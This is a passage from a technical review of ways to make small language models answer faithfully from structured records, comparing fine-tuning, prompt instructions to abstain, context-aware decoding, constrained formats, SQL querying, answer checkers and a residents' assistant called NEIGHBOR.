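The studies used different tests and starting points. For those that report a rate of errors or something close to it, one can at least compare how much of the initial error disappeared:

| Study | Source material | Starting point | Error before → after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues, Llama 3 8B with abstentions | Prose | No fine-tuning | 13 → 6 answers in 100 | 54% |
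| Nie and colleagues, DeepSeek 1.5B | Prose | Before reinforcement learning | 33.8% → 20.2% of answers | 40% |
| Nie and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Prose | Before reinforcement learning | 9.9% → 8.5% of answers | 14% |
| Lakara and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Prose | Ordinary fine-tuning | 27% → 23% of statements | 15% |
| *RSAT*, Qwen 2.5 7B | Tables | Stage 1 | 0.766 → 0.023 (1 − faithfulness) | 97% |
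| *RSAT*, Llama 3 1B | Tables | Stage 1 | 0.808 → 0.520 (1 − faithfulness) | 36% |

The 97% figure is the least trustworthy because the same measure was used as the reward and to evaluate the result. The 54% figure is based on a difference of seven answers. Duong and colleagues have no comparable error rate, but theirs is the only result on records that people checked, and the effect was moderate.

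The two studies on records didn't train models on unanswerable questions, and the abstention studies used prose or the model's memory instead of records. GRPO could combine records with abstention by training on records from which a program has removed the deciding field. An answer that names the missing field would earn a point, and any verdict would lose one. On the complete copy of the same record, the correct "yes" or "no" would be rewarded. Because the program knows which field it removed, it could score the verdicts without relying on a judge's opinion of what suits a student.

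## Which changes to the record, the prompt and the system help?

A developer can also change the record, the prompt, how the model selects words, or how answers are processed before users see them, all without retraining the model. These changes are usually quicker to try than training, but most of the evidence for them comes from studies of prose or of large models.

### Rewriting the record

The city record gives the model six bare numbers. A better version does the arithmetic in advance, defines the fields and lists important facts that are missing:

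| Field | Value | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 0.28 km² | A circle with a 300-metre radius, measured in a straight line |
| Pharmacies | 4 | Number on the map inside the circle |
| Restaurants | 1 | Number on the map inside the circle |
| Schools | 1 | Number on the map inside the circle, not counting universities |
| Taxi ranks | 2 | Number on the map inside the circle |
| Universities | 0 on the map | The map may be incomplete, and a campus may lie outside the circle |
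| Buildings | 198 (700 per km²) | Buildings of every kind, including shops and offices |
| Residential road | 1,516 m (5.4 km per km²) | Total length inside the circle |
| Rents | Not recorded | Nobody collected this |
| Distance to the nearest campus | Not recorded | Nobody collected this |

Code calculates the densities more reliably than a language model would. Perez computed every total and ratio in code, citing an earlier test in which none of 30 models got more than 67% of 700 map questions right. But each extra ratio is another number that a very small model can attach to the wrong field, as Perez's 1B models did, so it makes sense to add only the ratios users are likely to ask about.

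The definition of the area also affects which conclusions the record supports. Perez measured distances along the streets, so "within an easy walk" can follow from those records. It doesn't follow from records that define the area as a circle, because a school 250 metres away in a straight line may be on the far side of a railway.

*A Symbolic-Neural Framework for Context-Aware Evidence Extraction from Mobile SQLite Databases* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same database rows with and without column labels and tags showing where the data came from. Extraction was more accurate with the labels and tags. Opus is a large model and extraction is a simpler task than judging an area, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison with a small model. Definitions can also cause errors. Perez's models turned a general caution about population figures into a finding about Hanoi.

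Writing "not recorded" in a field distinguishes a missing value from a zero, which matters because some models treat an empty field as "no". The benefit is plausible but unmeasured, since none of the studies here compared those words with an empty field. A developer can't list every missing fact, but a general rule at the end of the record, such as "treat anything not listed here as unknown", would cover noise, crime and anything else a user might ask about.

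A program can sometimes fill a gap from the rest of the record. The instructions in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) allow this only when the visible data determine exactly one value. If the city record gave a total of eight amenities but left out the number of pharmacies, subtracting the other counts from the total would give four. Nothing in the record determines the rents, so that field has to stay empty.

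*How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) uses two scores for tables with missing values, one for answering correctly and one for acknowledging that values are missing. An evaluator could use the same scores to test a rewritten record.

### Telling the model to use only the record

A prompt for the city record might read: "Use only the record below. First list the fields relevant to the question, then any missing facts you need. Give a verdict only if the fields are enough to decide it. Otherwise write 'not in the data'."

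The order of the fields and the verdict matters because a model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the ones before it. If an answer opens with "Yes", the fields that follow can only justify that verdict. If it first lists the fields and notes which rents are missing, the verdict can take the missing rents into account. This argument is based on how models work, and none of the studies here tested the order on its own. Listing fields also doesn't guarantee that they support the conclusion. *RSAT* showed this with the cell citations its models produced before the second stage of training.

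Permission to abstain has a large measured effect. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, asked three older OpenAI models 50 questions about supplied text. The text settled only ten of them. For the others it was missing, contradictory or beside the point, and some prompts also demanded a confident answer. The table gives the share of all 50 questions with a hallucinated answer:

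| Model | No instruction | Told to abstain without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% |

With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions. In a second test, the models received 100 questions and no text, so they should always have abstained. The two newer models did, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained only 62 times. Weaker models may therefore need more than an instruction, although Mohammadi's one-sentence instruction worked well on Llama 3.1 8B.

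Other changes to prompts have done little or made things worse. Ren tried two prompts meant to stop Gemma 3n from deflecting midwives' questions, and its hallucination rate rose slightly. Ren concludes that faithfulness depends on the model and not the prompt, but these prompts were designed to make the model answer more often, so they are a poor test of whether grounding instructions work. Kochelka and colleagues' instruction to treat every triple as authoritative made almost no difference.

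In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) had five large models explain Formula 1 race strategy from timing data. Asking them to state every fact the data supported lowered their average coverage of the relevant facts from 60% to 47%, and coverage rose for only two of the five.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports the worst result. It tested models of up to 7 billion parameters with three prompt templates. Even when the supplied passage contained the answer, the models failed to extract it 85% to 100% of the time, mostly because they ignored the passage. However, Qwen3-4B reached 91% accuracy on Finnish patient records, so the choice of models, questions or scoring probably explains much of the difference.

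Instructions seem to work best when they require something the model can easily do, such as reporting that a fact is missing. They are unlikely to help a model that misreads the record.

### Changing how the model picks its words

At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed adjusting these scores with a method called context-aware decoding. The model runs twice, once with the record in the prompt and once without it, and a program combines the results:

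adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the record − a × score without the record

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In this invented example, a = 1:

| Next word | Score with the record | Score without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 |
| "unknown" | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.0 = 3.0 |

Ordinary decoding favours "yes", but the adjustment favours "unknown" because the record raised the score of "unknown" and left the score of "yes" unchanged. If these were the only two words available, the adjustment would raise the probability of "unknown" from 38% to 73%. "Unknown" becomes the more likely word for any a above one third.

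Context-aware decoding can also strengthen a hallucinated conclusion, because it favours words that the record makes more likely, whether or not the record supports them. Suppose the school and taxi ranks in the record raise the score of "yes" from 1.0 to 2.0, while "unknown" stays at 1.5. The adjusted scores are then 3.0 for "yes" and 1.5 for "unknown". ChatMap's verdicts cite real amenities, so the method might well have made them worse.

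The 2023 gains were large for models without instruction training. On questions whose passages contained a swapped answer, the score of GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters, rose from 19.1% to 41.2%. The score of FLAN-T5, a model of similar size already trained to follow instructions, rose only from 71.4% to 73.3%. The small models that developers use today are more like FLAN-T5.

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, compared the method with later variants on newer models. AdaCAD varies a from word to word, making it larger when the record changes the model's probabilities more. CoCoA also takes the model's confidence into account. Tao and Agrawal's own method, NWCAD, mostly switches between the scores with and without the supplied text instead of mixing them. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini judged the first three columns, and the last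 requires an exact match with the expected wording:

| Method | Swapped answer in the passage | Misleading passage | Maths problems with a table | Same problems, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 62.2% | 51.3% | 54.4% | 18.4% |
| Context-aware decoding | 64.0% | 32.5% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| AdaCAD | 66.1% | 48.5% | 54.4% | 34.4% |
| CoCoA | 66.4% | 39.7% | 50.6% | 30.2% |
| NWCAD | 67.0% | 52.2% | 54.4% | 36.0% |

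NWCAD appears to double accuracy on the tables under exact matching, but makes no difference when the judge scores the answers by meaning. The methods seem to have changed how the model worded its answers more than how well it read the table.

The "misleading passage" column measures factuality, not grounding. Those passages contain a plausible wrong detail and lack the answer, so a model can only answer correctly from what it learned in training. NWCAD is designed to preserve such answers. When the supplied text barely changes the model's probabilities and the model is already confident, NWCAD uses the scores from the run without the text. If a record contains no rents, the model could therefore answer the student's question about rents in Fatih from its training instead of the record.

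Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, also give the model's memory more weight when the model is more confident without the passage. Their method raised exact-match accuracy on questions with a wrong passage from below 6% to 16–33%. This helps when passages are unreliable, but it works against a system that is supposed to follow its record.

These methods also have practical drawbacks. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary decoding, according to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). The developer also needs access to the model's scores, which open-weight models provide but many commercial services don't. A large value of a can damage the text. When a was 2 in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), between a fifth and a quarter of the answers that counted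 as successes had the right name inside mangled text. Jiang and colleagues show that the adjustment can make answers run on or stop early, because it also amplifies the model's tendency to continue or stop.

More elaborate variants can be slower still. The three versions of the method in *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) took 1.4, 2.0 and 10.4 seconds per news summary.

### Why a fixed format doesn't ensure grounding

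Many applications need answers in a fixed format so that other software can read them. With constrained decoding, a program blocks any next word that would break the format. This guarantees valid syntax but doesn't check whether the record supports the content, so an answer can include the field "suits_student: yes" even when nothing in the record supports it.

An output format can force a model to guess. Suppose a model gives "unknown" a probability of 80%, "yes" 15% and "no" 5%, but the format allows only "yes" or "no". The program removes "unknown" and rescales the other two, which raises "yes" to 75%. The user sees a clear "yes", although the model would usually have abstained if the format had allowed it.

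A safer format for the student question would consist of the relevant fields, the missing facts, and a verdict of "yes", "no" or "unknown". The "unknown" option lets the model abstain, though it can still choose "yes" without evidence.

Constrained decoding can also be slow. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) tested it with small models on school maths problems, where it took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a simple prompt. Automatically improving the prompt gave more answers that were both correct and in the right format, and took about as long as the simple prompt.

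### Writing a query instead of reading rows

For large records, a model can write a database query and let the database find and count the rows. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) compared this approach with having a model read the rows directly, using the same tables. On cleanly structured tables, systems that wrote SQL queries got about 69% of questions right, while large models reading the rows got 38% to 52%. When the researchers moved some columns into free text, the query-writing systems fell to between 24% and 39%, while the models reading the rows lost at most 3.4 percentage points. Queries therefore suit counts and distances better than facts contained in a written description.

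Writing a correct query also requires knowing what the fields mean. Companies record this in a semantic layer, a shared set of definitions for business terms. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested these definitions with 100 questions about a retail database of 25 tables, one of which they later excluded. Each model wrote a single query per question, first with only the column names and types, and then with about four pages of definitions added to the prompt.

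| Model | Correct without definitions | Correct with definitions | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The database stored a daily snapshot of the stock in each shop. Without definitions, models often added up these snapshots, which gave totals about a thousand times too large. The queries ran without any error message, so a user would have had no warning.

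This is good evidence that definitions help, but it has limits. The researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, and an analyst who already knew the dataset wrote the document. All three models are large. About 30% of the answers were still wrong, and the definitions were only text in the prompt, so the models could ignore them. An enforced layer instead uses software to translate requests into queries and reject undefined terms. Rumiantsau and Fokeev describe a benchmark of such systems by another vendor, dbt Labs. In it, systems with an enforced layer mostly failed by refusing to answer, which is much better for grounding than failing with confident wrong numbers, as models writing SQL directly did.

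SQL has a useful rule for missing values. For the student with three conditions, the test might be

`campus_km <= 2 AND rent < 10000 AND bus_stop_m <= 300`

If the rent is null, SQL evaluates `rent < 10000` as unknown instead of false. With a campus 900 metres away and a bus stop nearby, the full condition is also unknown. With a campus 6 km away, it is false whatever the rent. Both results match the good answers in the paired test described earlier. But a query that filters on this condition returns no rows in either case, and the model may report both as "no". The query should return the value of the condition instead.

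A query can't supply a missing standard, though. If the model has to invent the conditions, even a correct query produces an unsupported verdict.

### Checking answers before release

A system can check each answer against the record and then withhold or rewrite any that fail. How much this helps depends on the checker's miss rate, the share of hallucinated answers that it accepts. If π is the share of answers that are hallucinated, m the miss rate and f the share of good answers that the checker wrongly rejects, then

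hallucinated share of released answers = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and the checker wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones:

| Miss rate | Hallucinated answers released | Good answers withheld | Hallucinated share of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 80 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 40 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 100 | 80 | 12.2% |

The detectors described earlier may miss hallucinated conclusions at a much higher rate than their average, because they were trained mostly on prose and handle arithmetic badly.

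Rewriting an answer until it passes can undo much of the checker's benefit. Suppose the model hallucinates on every retry of the 160 questions where the checker with a 20% miss rate flagged its answer. If each retry has an independent 20% chance of passing, allowing three rewrites lets through another 78 hallucinated answers, raising the total from 40 to 118. It would be safer to abstain after one failed rewrite.

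Hintsanen's checker doesn't use a trained detector. It asks the model the same question three times, and once more in different words, and calculates

support deficit = 1 − (agreement + stability + overlap) / 3

Agreement is the share of the three answers that match. Stability measures how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and overlap is the share of the answer's main words that also occur in the supplied text. The system blocks an answer if the deficit is above 0.55. With the checker alone, 18% to 24% of answers were hallucinated, compared with 0% to 6% with the instruction to abstain, but the checker didn't block answers to any answerable questions.

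The checker can miss a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. If ChatMap gave the same favourable verdict every time and named real amenities, agreement might be 1, stability 0.8 and overlap 0.5. The deficit would be only 0.23, and the system would release the verdict. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini usually followed the same one each time, and the checker let through 70% of those answers.

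With structured data, a program can instead extract the claims and compare them with the fields. Santillana's program did this for the race explanations, then reported the wrong claims and missing relevant facts to the model. After a few rounds, the share of GPT-5.4-mini's claims that were supported rose from 64% to 88%. The same program also computed the final score, so some of the gain may come from wording that it is more likely to mark as supported.

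The program also missed invented details of a kind it wasn't built to extract. Given data that showed only that a driver's teammate was "protected", one model wrote that the teammate was Verstappen and that the move had swung the title fight. The answer still got a perfect score. To catch such inventions, or a verdict like "suits a university student", a checker has to reject any claim it can't match to a field, even though this will also block some reasonable inferences.

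For routine facts, a system may not need a language model to write the answer. A template such as "The map shows [number] pharmacies within 300 metres" can't add a judgement. Santillana's template texts had no unsupported claims. Small models fine-tuned on those texts, including one with a billion parameters, did almost as well, but mostly by reproducing the templates. Using the template directly takes less computation and is safer. A template can still be wrong if its author turns a missing entry into "there are no universities", and it can't answer a question nobody anticipated.

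### NEIGHBOR

*NEIGHBOR* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes an assistant that combines several of these measures to answer residents' questions about things like repairs and service charges in an East Asian city. It uses Qwen3-235B, a large model, fine-tuned with LoRA on 7,824 examples of how service staff should answer. The model can search documents and write queries about the resident's own records. A program checks the table and field names in each query, and the database account can't change any data.

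Seven versions of the system answered 300 questions, and an expert rated each version's answers to 50 of them out of 10. Six of the versions show the effect of adding or removing each part:

| System | Fine-tuned | Documents | Database | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | No | No | 4.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | 5.10 |
| Untuned assistant | No | Yes | Yes | 5.86 |
| NEIGHBOR without the database | Yes | Yes | No | 7.16 |
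| NEIGHBOR without documents | Yes | No | Yes | 6.82 |
| NEIGHBOR | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7.74 |

Removing the database lowered the score by 0.58 points, and removing the documents lowered it by 0.92. Giving the untuned model both sources added 0.76 points, and fine-tuning added another 1.88. The training examples contained facts from public service materials, so part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from learning those facts rather than using the sources better.

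Avoiding fabricated or contradicted facts counts for only a quarter of the score, and the rest includes empathy, brevity and practical usefulness. Fine-tuning added 1.18 points to the factual part. Serious faults, such as an invented policy or contact detail, appeared in 14% of Qwen3-8B's answers and in none of the 200 answers from the four versions with tools.

An LLM judge scored the same answers and ranked the version without the database first. It counted any specific detail missing from the reference answer as fabricated, and the database supplied many such details. The expert accepted these details if they didn't contradict the reference. For one question about fees, all three fine-tuned versions gave the same rates per square metre, which the reference left out. The expert gave each version 8 for factual reliability, and the judge gave 2 or 3. Neither the expert nor the judge saw the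 retrieved documents or records, so they couldn't check whether the rates came from there.
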